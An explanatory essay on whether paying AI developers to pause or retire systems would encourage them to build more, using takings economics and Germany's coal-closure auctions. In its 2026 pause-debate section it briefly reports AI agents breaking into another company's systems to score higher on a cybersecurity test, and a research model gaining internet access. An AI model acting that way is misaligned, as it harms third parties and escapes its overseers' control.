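# Would paying AI developers to close or pause their systems encourage them to build more? Lessons from Germany's coal auctions and other closure payments

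## What would it mean to pay an AI developer to close or pause a system?

A closure payment is money that an owner receives for shutting down or idling an asset earlier than the owner would have chosen. Governments have used such payments to close coal plants and retire fishing vessels. Germany, for example, ran auctions in which coal plant owners bid for the money. Some people who fear what advanced AI could do want its developers to slow down or stop, and closure payments are one conceivable way to get them to do so. But a promise to pay for closures also gives firms a reason to have something they can be paid to close. Whether AI developers would respond by building more depends largely on how the payment compares with the cost of creating another system that qualifies for it.

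Suppose a government offered developers $40,000 for every advanced AI chip they handed over for destruction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. A developer with 10,000 of them would have spent roughly $310 million and could collect $400 million, and so could anyone who bought another 10,000 after hearing of the offer. At $20,000 a chip, nobody would buy new hardware to surrender it, though owners of outdated chips might still accept the offer.

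In this example, the chip is the eligible unit, the thing the scheme pays for. Buying chips to surrender them is building for payment, which means creating or enlarging an asset because it may later earn a closure payment.

Whether an existing owner accepts depends on forgone profit, the future profit, in today's money, that the owner gives up by closing early. If a chip would earn its owner $60,000 over the rest of its working life, after power and staff costs, the owner will refuse a government offer of $40,000. If it would earn only $5,000, the owner will accept, and the government will have paid $35,000 more than necessary.

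Additionality is the extent to which a payment causes a closure that would not have happened anyway. Developers replace their chips every few years, and a government that pays to shut down a chip in its last month of use gets almost nothing. Moral hazard is riskier or more harmful behaviour by someone who expects another party to bear the cost. A developer that expects the state to cover the loss might begin a dangerous project that it would otherwise have rejected as too likely to end in a forced stop.

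### What the money could buy

A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that sets a model's internal parameters. Anyone paying a developer to stop a run would have to define what counts as one. Scher and colleagues do this for their proposed ban by setting thresholds in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs. Under their example figures, developers would need official approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

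Suppose a payment scheme used the lower threshold of 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s working at about half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would cross it in about a week. Anyone with half a million dollars of hardware could then start a new qualifying run every few days. At 10²⁴, the same cluster would need two years. A high threshold therefore makes a qualifying run much more expensive, but it doesn't address runs that exist only as plans. A developer can announce a run and cancel it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it would ever have happened.

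Paying a developer to stop a training run mostly buys time. The developer keeps its chips, staff, data and earlier models, and can start again when the payments end. Some progress would also continue in the meantime. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, notes that during a pause on training, companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

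Retiring a deployed model means withdrawing it from customers and perhaps deleting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers routinely withdraw old models once newer ones replace them, so a payment would often reward a retirement that was going to happen anyway. A developer can also turn one model into several with a little further training, so a scheme that paid per model would need a rule for whether each variant counts. If the developer has already published the weights, withdrawing the model changes little because other people have copies.

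Chips are the closest thing in AI to a megawatt of coal capacity. They are physical objects, their supply chain is concentrated, and training a frontier AI system (a model at or near the highest level of capability of its time) takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on chips for these reasons. A payer could buy idleness, where the owner keeps the chips but switches them off for an agreed period, or surrender, where the owner gives them up for good. Idleness should cost less, but the owner could resume at once. In both cases, the cost of one more eligible unit is easy to look up because chips, unlike training runs and models, have a market price.

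Buying a whole company to shut it down would give the buyer its models, chips and contracts together, but it would be extraordinarily expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported in September that the leaked share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even after a purchase at those prices, researchers could resign and found another firm, and investors who had just watched the last one sell for a trillion dollars would have good reason to back them. The buyer could also pay the researchers not to do similar work for some years, but this would add to the cost and last only as long as their contracts.

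### Who might pay

A national government is the obvious candidate to pay, because it has tax revenue and can enforce the bargain. It can also forbid the activity outright, though whether the US Constitution would then require it to compensate owners is a separate legal question. The difficulty for a government acting alone is how much delay it would get. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, arguing that an American pause would also slow China, since Chinese firms would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Both could be right, in which case the gap would still close, but more slowly than a simple count of months suggests.

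A group of states could pay together, which would address part of that problem, but they would have to agree on how much each contributes. Rival developers might also pay. A firm gains customers when a competitor stops, so it may value the stop more than any government does. Antitrust law is an obstacle to such payments, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent even a coordinated pause without payments.

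Donors are the remaining possible payers. People who want to slow AI have informally suggested buying and retiring most advanced AI projects, at least in the West, and have compared this to buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground. They wondered whether a trillion dollars might be enough, but that looks low given the valuations Basu reported, since either company alone would now cost more. One worry in the same discussion was that new organisations would fill the gap. That worry matters more than the total bill when comparing the payment with the cost of building, because founding an AI company costs a tiny fraction of what buying a leading one does.

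### The pause debate in 2026

Some leaders of the firms that a government would have to pay now support finding ways to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter.

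The letter asked for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

By then OpenAI had stopped some work on its own. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)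 describes a broader halt, from 20 September to 1 October, to training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI bore the cost of these pauses itself. A closure payment scheme in force that summer could have paid OpenAI for pauses it would have made anyway, and so failed the test of additionality. But a company that stops for two weeks to deal with its own accident has not shown that it would stop for a year without payment while its competitors carry on.

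Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the fuller case for slowing down in September. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him what a more capable group of misbehaving agents might do. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
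- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. None of the three steps includes payment. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the help Amodei wanted from Washington was an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, agreed the same day. Altman later said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

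The likely reason to ask for coordination rather than money is that most of the cost of pausing comes from pausing alone. To use invented figures, suppose a year's pause would cost a developer $10 billion in delayed sales if every rival paused too, and $40 billion if the rivals carried on and took its customers. A government that wanted only this firm to stop would have to offer it $40 billion. A rule or treaty that stopped everyone would cut the firm's loss to $10 billion without any payment. Amodei similarly expected a coordinated strategy to buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The profit an AI developer forgoes therefore depends on who else stops, so it is not a fixed property of a chip or a model.

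The White House was unreceptive. President Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Vice President Vance said that the administration was concerned about the technology, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026). The remark most relevant to payment came a week later, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can just stop and does not need anyone to force it. 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) relayed his remarks from Business Insider.

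On that view, a closure payment would give firms money for something they are already free to do. The view has some force where a firm would lose little by stopping. It is much weaker where a firm that stops alone would lose its market to competitors, which is the situation the chief executives were describing. In any case, an administration that backs the $500 billion Stargate programme of data centres is unlikely to pay for data centres to sit idle.

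The government did obtain a promise on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes the pact as self-policing, with outside evaluators, independent board oversight and a vague reference to future laws.

The proposals have become more specific since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By early December he was proposing that companies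 pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and possibly that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain.

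A few days later, Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development, but only if it was global and verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) reported on 7 December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He warned against a delay by the United States alone. This is slightly at odds with "infeasible and undesirable", though perhaps he thinks the condition is very hard to meet. Because the condition concerns what rivals do, a payment from Washington to Anthropic would not satisfy it.

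### Do any of the proposals include payment?

The most developed plan for a halt comes from Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs, restrict research and put all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The incentives they describe are for states. A state that joins might gain security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while one that refuses might face sanctions or visa bans.

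These inducements do not rise with every extra chip that a country's firms install, so they give those firms little reason to build more in the hope of being paid. The one partial exception concerns seats on the council governing the agreement, which Scher and colleagues expect may admit further states with "specific leverage over AI development". A government that wanted a seat could try to acquire such leverage by expanding its AI industry before the negotiations. The reward would be influence rather than cash, but it would still be an incentive to build.

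The AI Futures Project would limit owners' losses in a different way. Its simplest option for the United States is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government might enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Revenue from existing models would partly replace the compensation offered in a paid scheme, and owners would bear any remaining loss. Chips without customers would stand idle, so a firm that added more than its customers needed would earn nothing from the extra chips during the pause.

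The same group's longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes the American and Chinese governments acting to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, it presented it as a recommendation and did not mention compensating owners. Readers who debated the announcement took the plan to mean that the stock of data centres would keep growing while governments held back progress in algorithms. One of them preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. Paying owners to give up chips would fit that reader's alternative better than it would fit the plan.

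That leaves the informal idea of a donor buyout as the clearest suggestion that anyone should pay AI developers to stop. So far it consists of questions about price and feasibility, with no rules about who would qualify or from what date. No government has adopted or formally proposed a paid pause in AI development, so evidence on whether firms build more in order to collect closure payments has to come from industries in which governments did pay.

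## How can a promise to pay for closure lead firms to build more?

A firm deciding whether to build something that the government may later close has to allow for two outcomes. The asset may run for its full working life, or the government may shut it early and pay. The firm will build if the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, at least covers the cost of building:

(1 − q)R + q(r + S) ≥ K

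K is the cost of building the asset, and q is the chance that it closes early. R is the profit it would earn over a full life, r is the profit it would earn before an early closure, and S is the closure payment. All amounts are in today's money, and R and r are profits before subtracting K. The profit lost to early closure is R − r, so the firm is fully compensated when S = R − r.

Suppose a power plant would cost $100 million to build and has a 40% chance of being closed early. It would earn $120 million over a full life, or $30 million before an early closure. With no payment for closure, its expected earnings are 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 30, or $84 million, so the firm does not build it. Full compensation would cover the $90 million in earnings lost to early closure. The firm would then receive $120 million in either case, so it builds the plant.

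Project B is a worse plant. It would earn $90 million over a full life, which is less than it costs, or $22.5 million before an early closure. Full compensation of $67.5 million makes it worth $90 million, so the firm still does not build it. A payment of $140 million makes it worth $119 million, which is enough for the firm to build it.

| $ million | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | 100 | 100 |
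| Value with no payment | 84 | 63 |
| Value with full compensation | 120 | 90 |
| Value with a payment of 140 | 140 | 119 |

Full compensation removes the risk of closure from the firm's decision, so the firm builds whatever would be profitable if plants were never closed. Economists call the result overinvestment. An early closure still destroys $90 million of profit, but taxpayers now bear the loss. On average, the government spends $36 million on project A (40% of $90 million). The firm keeps $20 million of that as profit, and the other $16 million covers building costs that the plant will not earn back. These figures don't include the harm that made the government want to close such plants.

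A payment above forgone profit gives the owner a reason to hope for closure. Project B loses the firm $10 million if it runs for its full life, but makes the firm $62.5 million if the government closes it and pays $140 million. A firm that builds B in the hope of closure is building for payment. The market will support only so many plants like A, because each new one lowers the price of electricity. Plants like B depend much less on customers, so firms can keep adding them until the government runs out of money or lowers its offer.

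Rearranging the rule gives the smallest payment that makes a project worth building:

S = (R − r) + (K − R)/q

For project A, this threshold is 90 − 50, or $40 million. For project B, it is 67.5 + 25, or $92.5 million. A government can therefore cause overinvestment while paying far less than full compensation. Half of project A's forgone profit, $45 million, would be enough. Project B's threshold is also below its building cost, because the plant earns something from customers as well. Comparing the payment with the cost of one more eligible unit is a good first check, but it is slightly lenient, because the payment has to cover only the part of the cost that the asset would not otherwise earn back. The threshold equals the full cost when a firm buys something only to surrender it, as with the offer of $40,000 for a $31,000 chip, where closure is certain and the chip earns nothing beforehand.

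Project B's threshold also depends on how likely the firm thinks closure is. The payment would have to reach $167.5 million if the firm saw a 10% chance of closure, but only $77.5 million if closure were certain. A funded scheme with published prices may lead to much more building than a vague hint of money.

### Overinvestment in theory

The standard analysis of overinvestment concerns land that a government might take for a road. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed that if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use the land, owners invest the efficient amount when they are paid nothing for it, but not when they are fully compensated. The efficient amount is the one that yields the most value overall, given the chance that what they build will be demolished for the road.

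In *Takings and Givings*, Shapiro (2012) gives the example of a building project that would return 9% when the market interest rate is 8%. There is a 20% chance that the government will take the site and destroy the building. With full compensation, the investor gets 9% either way, and so builds. Shapiro puts the expected return without compensation at 7.2%, which is below the interest rate, so the investor does not build. This figure is too high because it counts the lost return but not the lost capital. An investor who puts in $100 and has an 80% chance of getting back $109 can expect $87.20, a loss of nearly 13%.

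The same reasoning applies to how much an owner spends on a site. In the version that Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out, an owner spends x on improvements, which gives the land a market value of V(x). Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The government takes the land with probability p and pays compensation of C(x). The owner chooses x to maximise

pC(x) + (1 − p)V(x) − x

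The value to society has the same form, except that the fixed worth of the land in public use replaces C(x). Society therefore does best if the owner keeps spending until (1 − p)V′(x) = 1, where V′(x) is the value that one more dollar adds. The owner, however, keeps spending until pC′(x) + (1 − p)V′(x) = 1. The two conditions match if C′(x) is zero, which means that extra spending does not raise the compensation.

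As an invented example, suppose V(x) is 20 times the square root of x, with both in thousands of dollars, and p is 0.4. Society does best if the owner spends $36,000, which makes the land worth $120,000. An owner who expects full compensation spends $100,000, which makes it worth $200,000. After allowing for the 40% chance of losing everything, the smaller investment yields society an expected net gain of $36,000, and the larger one only $20,000. If the government promised a flat $120,000 whatever the owner did, the owner would spend $36,000.

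So the moral hazard comes from a payment that grows with the investment. Any fixed payment, including zero, avoids it. This is less reassuring for power plants than for land, because a firm can build another plant but nobody can create another parcel in the path of a road. A fixed sum per plant gives the owner no reason to enlarge it, but may give someone else a strong reason to build another.

Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument from land to changes in government policy generally, including tax reform and deregulation. Kaplow argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like other uncertainty, which markets usually handle without public compensation. Adler's *Legal Transitions* credits Kaplow's article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its time.

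Kaplow returns to the subject in *Transition Policy* (2003) with the example of a product that may turn out to be dangerous. If its makers expect no compensation for a ban, they will invest less the more likely the danger seems, which is what everyone else should want. If they expect the government to cover part of their loss, they will ignore that part and invest too much. Kaplow adds that some of this reasoning holds even if the ban is a mistake. The ban makes equipment worthless either way, so it is better to have built less of it.

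The result for land has limits, some of which Blume and colleagues pointed out. If owners can influence the government's decision, neither zero nor full compensation is efficient in general. Miceli and Segerson explain that an owner who expects too little compensation may build more to make the land too valuable to take, while one who expects too much may let the land's private value fall so that the government will take it. Refusing to pay can therefore cause extra building too. Kaplow doubts that this matters much for roads, because they need large blocks of land and an owner who builds more also has more to lose. It may matter more in an industry with a few large owners, where one firm's expansion could change what a closure would cost the whole country.

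In Miceli's model in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (2007), the compensation rule has no effect on how much landowners invest, but the landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires. Power companies do not decide how many closures the public will buy, so the finding probably does not apply to them.

### Enlarging, waiting and inflating the record

Firms that already own something eligible have cheaper ways to respond, such as enlarging it. The investment rule then applies only to the addition, which can be worthwhile even if the firm never uses it. Suppose extra capacity costs $5 million, earns nothing and would raise the closure payment by $15 million. With a 40% chance of closure, it raises the expected payment by $6 million, which is more than it costs, so the owner will add it.

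Owners can also delay closures they had already planned. Suppose an old plant loses $4 million a year and its owner plans to close it now. The government then signals that it may pay $20 million for such plants in two years, and the owner thinks the chance is one in two. Waiting would cost the owner $8 million but bring an expected payment of $10 million, so the plant stays open. If the government does pay, it will have spent $20 million on a closure that would have happened two years earlier for free. Additionality is negative in this case, because the offer has added two years of pollution.

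Owners can also often influence the measure that officials use to set the payment, such as past output or expected profit. Blume and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Compensation for Takings*, argue that the nature of the compensation should depend on how far owners can do this.

Owners sometimes produce more to raise their closure payment. If a scheme pays $5 for every unit that a plant produced in a reference year, and each extra unit sells for $3 less than it costs to make, an owner who is confident of the money will run the plant harder at a loss, because the payment leaves him $2 ahead on each extra unit. Often firms only exaggerate their forecasts. A firm can predict high prices and few breakdowns to inflate the profit it says it would lose by closing. Shapiro notes that an owner who is sure of receiving whatever price he names will name one far above the lowest he would accept.

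A payment too small to justify building a new plant can still lead an owner to keep an old one open or exaggerate a forecast, because the payment may far exceed the cost of doing either. Keeping the old plant open costs $4 million a year, and rewriting a forecast costs almost nothing. If the payment rises with the harm that a closure would avoid, an owner also has a reason to make the plant look more dangerous, and a firm with nothing to close may threaten to build something.

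### Why "only once" is hard to believe

The government could pay off the existing plants and announce that it will never pay again. If firms believe the announcement, nobody will build project B. But if somebody built it anyway, the government would want to pay to close it.

This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance is one the government will later want to abandon. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, they are worth protecting with dams and levees. If people believed the government when it said it would not protect houses there, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that it will if enough of them move in, so they build houses and the government then builds the dams and levees.

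Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best available choice at every date, taking earlier decisions as given. In this example, the houses are already there when the government decides whether to build levees, so it gives no weight to the fact that people built there because they expected levees. Each of the government's choices is reasonable at the time, but the outcome is worse than if a rule had restricted those choices.

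Closure payments fit this pattern closely. Suppose a coal plant would earn its owner another $90 million and do another $150 million of harm. Once the plant exists, a government that cannot order it to shut is better off paying $100 million to close it, whatever the government said beforehand. It will face the same choice when firms build more plants. Having paid once also makes a promise not to pay again less believable, because firms now know that the government thinks such closures are worth the money.

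Even a small chance that the government will break its promise can be enough to make a firm build. Suppose the firm behind project B thinks the government will either offer another $140 million or leave the plant alone. The project is then worth $90 million plus $72.5 million times the chance of another payment, so it covers its $100 million cost once that chance reaches 14%.

Kaplow similarly argues that it may be best for people to expect no disaster relief and for the government to provide it anyway, but this works only until people learn to expect relief. He also discusses a one-time tax on capital, which raises a lot of revenue without discouraging investment as long as investors believe it will never recur. A government that imposes such a tax may frighten investors away for years, so it has a strong reason not to. Breaking a promise not to pay brings no such penalty, because the firms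 that could punish the government are the ones it pays.

Firms may expect payment even without a promise. CESifo's *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations* reports research showing that investors expect compensation when climate policy makes energy assets lose their value. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues trace the same problem in fishing to vessel owners who anticipate government buybacks. They doubt that tradable catch quotas would fully remove it.

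Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government let competitors copy it, but few people would seriously propose this because they understand that it would discourage later inventions. But patent law covers a steady stream of inventors, while a closure scheme may come up once in a generation, after the politicians who made the promise have left office. The government also may not be free to make the promise where a constitution entitles owners to compensation.

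### Paying for consent

Some economists who accept the reasoning about land still see a case for compensation. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *The Economics of Eminent Domain*, call the logic of the no-compensation result "unassailable", but they list several counter-arguments, including that compensation insures cautious owners and restrains governments from taking too much. Blume and colleagues themselves allowed that a government that considers only its own budget may need to pay for what it takes. Kaplow replies that a government does not receive all the benefits of its actions either, so making it pay all the costs could lead it to do too little.

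When the assets are harmful, it matters more that the government may be unable to close them without paying. If owners or coal regions can block any closure that does not compensate them, refusing to pay keeps the plants open.

Project A was worth only $84 million without payment because the firm feared an unpaid closure. If unpaid closures never happen, the plant is worth $120 million with or without a promise of full compensation, so the firm builds it either way. Only a payment above forgone profit would then encourage construction.

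There is some evidence that consent to coal closures depends on money. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) identified 43 countries that had pledged to phase out coal power by a given date and 24 that had policies to compensate those who would lose out. Every country with a large coal fleet (at least 20 gigawatts) and a relatively ambitious pledge had such a policy, while 20 countries with smaller fleets and little or no coal mining planned no compensation. Planned compensation totalled about $209 billion, or roughly $37.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

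This association does not justify the word "necessary" in the title. Countries that give up more coal have more people to compensate, whether or not those people could have stopped the closures. Much of the money would also go to recipients other than plant owners. Excluding international partnerships that do not specify how countries will divide the funds, coal mining and power companies would receive about $23 billion, or 23%, while 65% would go to regional development. A grant to a coal region may win votes for a closure without giving a power company any reason to build.

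Kaplow accepts that compensation can reduce opposition to good reforms, but points out that it can also reduce opposition to bad ones. He sees some reason for optimism, because when a reform's benefits exceed its costs, it is possible in principle to compensate every loser and still leave people better off. But he worries that only politically influential losers would be paid. He also warns that interest groups will lobby harder for a privilege if they expect compensation when they lose it. By the same reasoning, a coal company that expects a closure payment would lobby harder for its original permit.

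Whether buying consent is worthwhile then depends on how much new building the payment causes. Suppose that ten existing plants would each earn $90 million in profit and do $150 million of harm if they stayed open. Closing all ten yields a net gain of $600 million. The government offers a flat $140 million per plant, and firms see a 40% chance that it will do the same again, so some of them build project B. Each new plant wastes $37 million, because it costs $100 million to build and has expected earnings of $63 million from operating. If it would also do $200 million of harm over a full life, or $50 million if closed early, its expected harm is $140 million. The total loss is $177 million per new plant, so the scheme is worthwhile only if it leads to no more than three new plants. An offer of $90 million would have been just enough to persuade the existing owners to close, and at that price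 nobody would build project B.

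## Did Germany's coal auctions reward the building of new plants?

Germany paid the owners of some very new coal plants to close them, but the payments were far too small to make building such a plant worthwhile. The highest bid allowed in any auction was €165,000 per megawatt (MW), while the government's benchmark for the cost of building coal capacity was €1.5 million per MW. The auctions may have led a few owners to keep loss-making plants open, because waiting for a payment cost much less than building a plant to earn one.

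### How the auctions worked

In June 2018, the German cabinet appointed the Coal Commission, with members from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research and the coal regions, to plan an end to coal power. The commission reported in January 2019, and parliament adopted most of its plan in the coal exit law of 3 July 2020. The law requires coal capacity to fall from about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2020 to 30 GW by the end of 2022, 17 GW by the end of 2030 and zero by the end of 2038. These targets are set out in *Coal phase-out under KVBG Act* (2021) by the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates Germany's electricity networks and ran the auctions.

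According to *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022), Germany decided to pay owners because its constitution strongly protects them against expropriation. The government also wanted to avoid lawsuits like those that followed its nuclear exit.

The law fixed closure dates and payments for large plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. Owners of hard coal plants and of lignite plants up to 150 MW could instead enter a series of reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to accept the lowest payment. Each owner submitted a sealed bid for the sum it wanted per MW. Winners received what they had bid, so payments within a round could differ widely. The bid cap, the highest payment allowed, fell from €165,000 per MW in the first round to €89,000 in the seventh and last. Winners had to stop burning coal, but they could convert the plant to gas or biomass and keep running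 it.

When owners offered more capacity than the government wanted, the agency divided each plant's bid per MW by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per MW over the previous three years. It then accepted bids from the lowest result upwards until it had enough capacity. From the second round, it also added a surcharge when ranking plants that the grid was likely to need, which made them less likely to win but did not raise the payment.

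When owners offered to close too little capacity, every valid bid won. From the fifth round on, the agency made up any shortfall by ordering the oldest plants, without compensation, to stop burning coal. After the last round, it could close plants only through such orders.

Owners who had modernised a plant could have it ranked as up to three years younger on the list of oldest plants. To get the full three years, they had to have invested at least 15% of the benchmark of €1.5 million per MW, or €225,000 per MW, which is more than any auction would have paid for the plant. Only investments made between 2010 and 2019 counted, so owners could not improve a plant's ranking by investing in response to the 2020 law. This restriction worked much like a cut-off date, after which newly built or enlarged assets cannot qualify for payment.

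### The seven rounds

| Round | Year | Sought (MW) | Awarded (MW) | Bid cap (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 |
| 2 | 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 |
| 3 | 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 |
| 4 | 2021 | 433 | 532 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 | 2022 | 1,223 | 1,016 | 107,000 | 0–107,000 |
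| 6 | 2022 | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 | 2023 | 542 | 280 | 89,000 | 45,000–85,200 |

Owners competed hard at first. The average winning bid in round 1 was €66,259 per MW, well below the cap, and the round cost about €317 million in total, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Prices fell further in round 2, which three plants won. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) attributes the low bids to competition.

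Competition then weakened. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that all eleven bidders won in round 3, at an average of €102,799 per MW. Round 4 attracted enough bids, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany chooses three more coal plants to go offline by 2023*, but the highest winning bidder still received the legal maximum. Enerdata reported that in round 5 the agency accepted every bid except one that arrived late, and that the average fell to €45,000 per MW. The only eligible bid in round 6, for a 472 MW unit at Zolling in Bavaria, won at the legal maximum, according to TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022). Only small plants were entered in the last round, and their combined capacity was about half of what the government wanted.

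*Auctions to phase out coal power* (Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen, 2023) puts the cost of the first five rounds at around €700 million for 10 GW, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two rounds were small and would bring the total to roughly €760 million.

### Why new plants won the first round

Modern plants supplied about two-thirds of the capacity that won in round 1, according to Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down* (2020). That figure includes older plants extensively modernised since 2009. Three recently opened units accounted for 49% of the winning capacity. Two were at Moorburg in Hamburg, which the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall opened in 2015. The third was Westfalen E, which the German company RWE opened in 2014.

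The main reason was the carbon adjustment. Suppose a modern plant emits 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year per MW and its owner bids €100,000 per MW. An old plant emits 2,000 tonnes per MW, and its owner bids €60,000. The modern plant's bid is €25 per tonne and the old plant's is €30, so the modern plant wins even though it costs the government €40,000 more per MW. The old plant's owner would have to bid less than €50,000 per MW to beat it.

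In this example, the old plant emits less only because it runs less. If it emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the modern plant emits 0.8, the old plant runs for 2,000 hours a year and the modern one for 5,000. When the modern plant closes, old plants will probably generate some of the electricity it would have produced, emitting 25% more carbon dioxide per unit. Something like this seems to have happened in 2022, when Germany had to use its remaining coal plants more. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen found that the closures had left the plants still in use about 2% more carbon-intensive.

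Modern plants also had reasons to enter early. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advised the energy industry's association on the auction design, points out that the caps were going to fall. Coal plants were also running less each year, so a modern plant's three-year emissions record would probably help its bid less in a later round.

The same rule gave owners some reason to pollute more, because higher emissions improved a bid's ranking. If the owner of the modern plant in the example raised its emissions by 10% for three years, it could bid €110,000 and keep its place. But the plant would emit an extra 1,200 tonnes per MW to gain €10,000, so this would be profitable only if the owner lost less than about €8 on each extra tonne. Frontier Economics calls the strategy a significant gamble. Owners could not try it for round 1 once the law had passed, because that round counted emissions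 from 2017 to 2019.

### What Moorburg and Westfalen E received

RWE received €216 million for Westfalen E and an older plant at Ibbenbüren, according to Scott and colleagues, or about €139,000 per MW across the two. Since no winning bid in the round exceeded €150,000 per MW, Westfalen E's share must have been between €97 million and €115 million. Building a plant of its size (764 MW) would cost about €1.15 billion at the government's benchmark, so the payment was at most a tenth of the construction cost.

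Vattenfall got much less for Moorburg. After RWE's share, about €101 million of the round's budget remained for everyone else. Even if all the other winners had bid the round's lowest price, Vattenfall could have received at most about €91 million for Moorburg's 1,600 MW, or €57,000 per MW. At the benchmark, a plant of that size would cost €2.4 billion, so the auction covered less than 4% of that cost.

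Scott and colleagues calculate that Vattenfall could have bid much more and still won, which suggests to them that it badly wanted to close the plant. They think the Swedish government may have pressed it to get out of coal. RWE faced pressure from investors. Carbon prices and growing wind and solar power were also making coal less profitable, so each company probably gave up only a modest profit by closing its plant. Both had already lost much of what they spent on building their plants, and the auction returned only a little of it.

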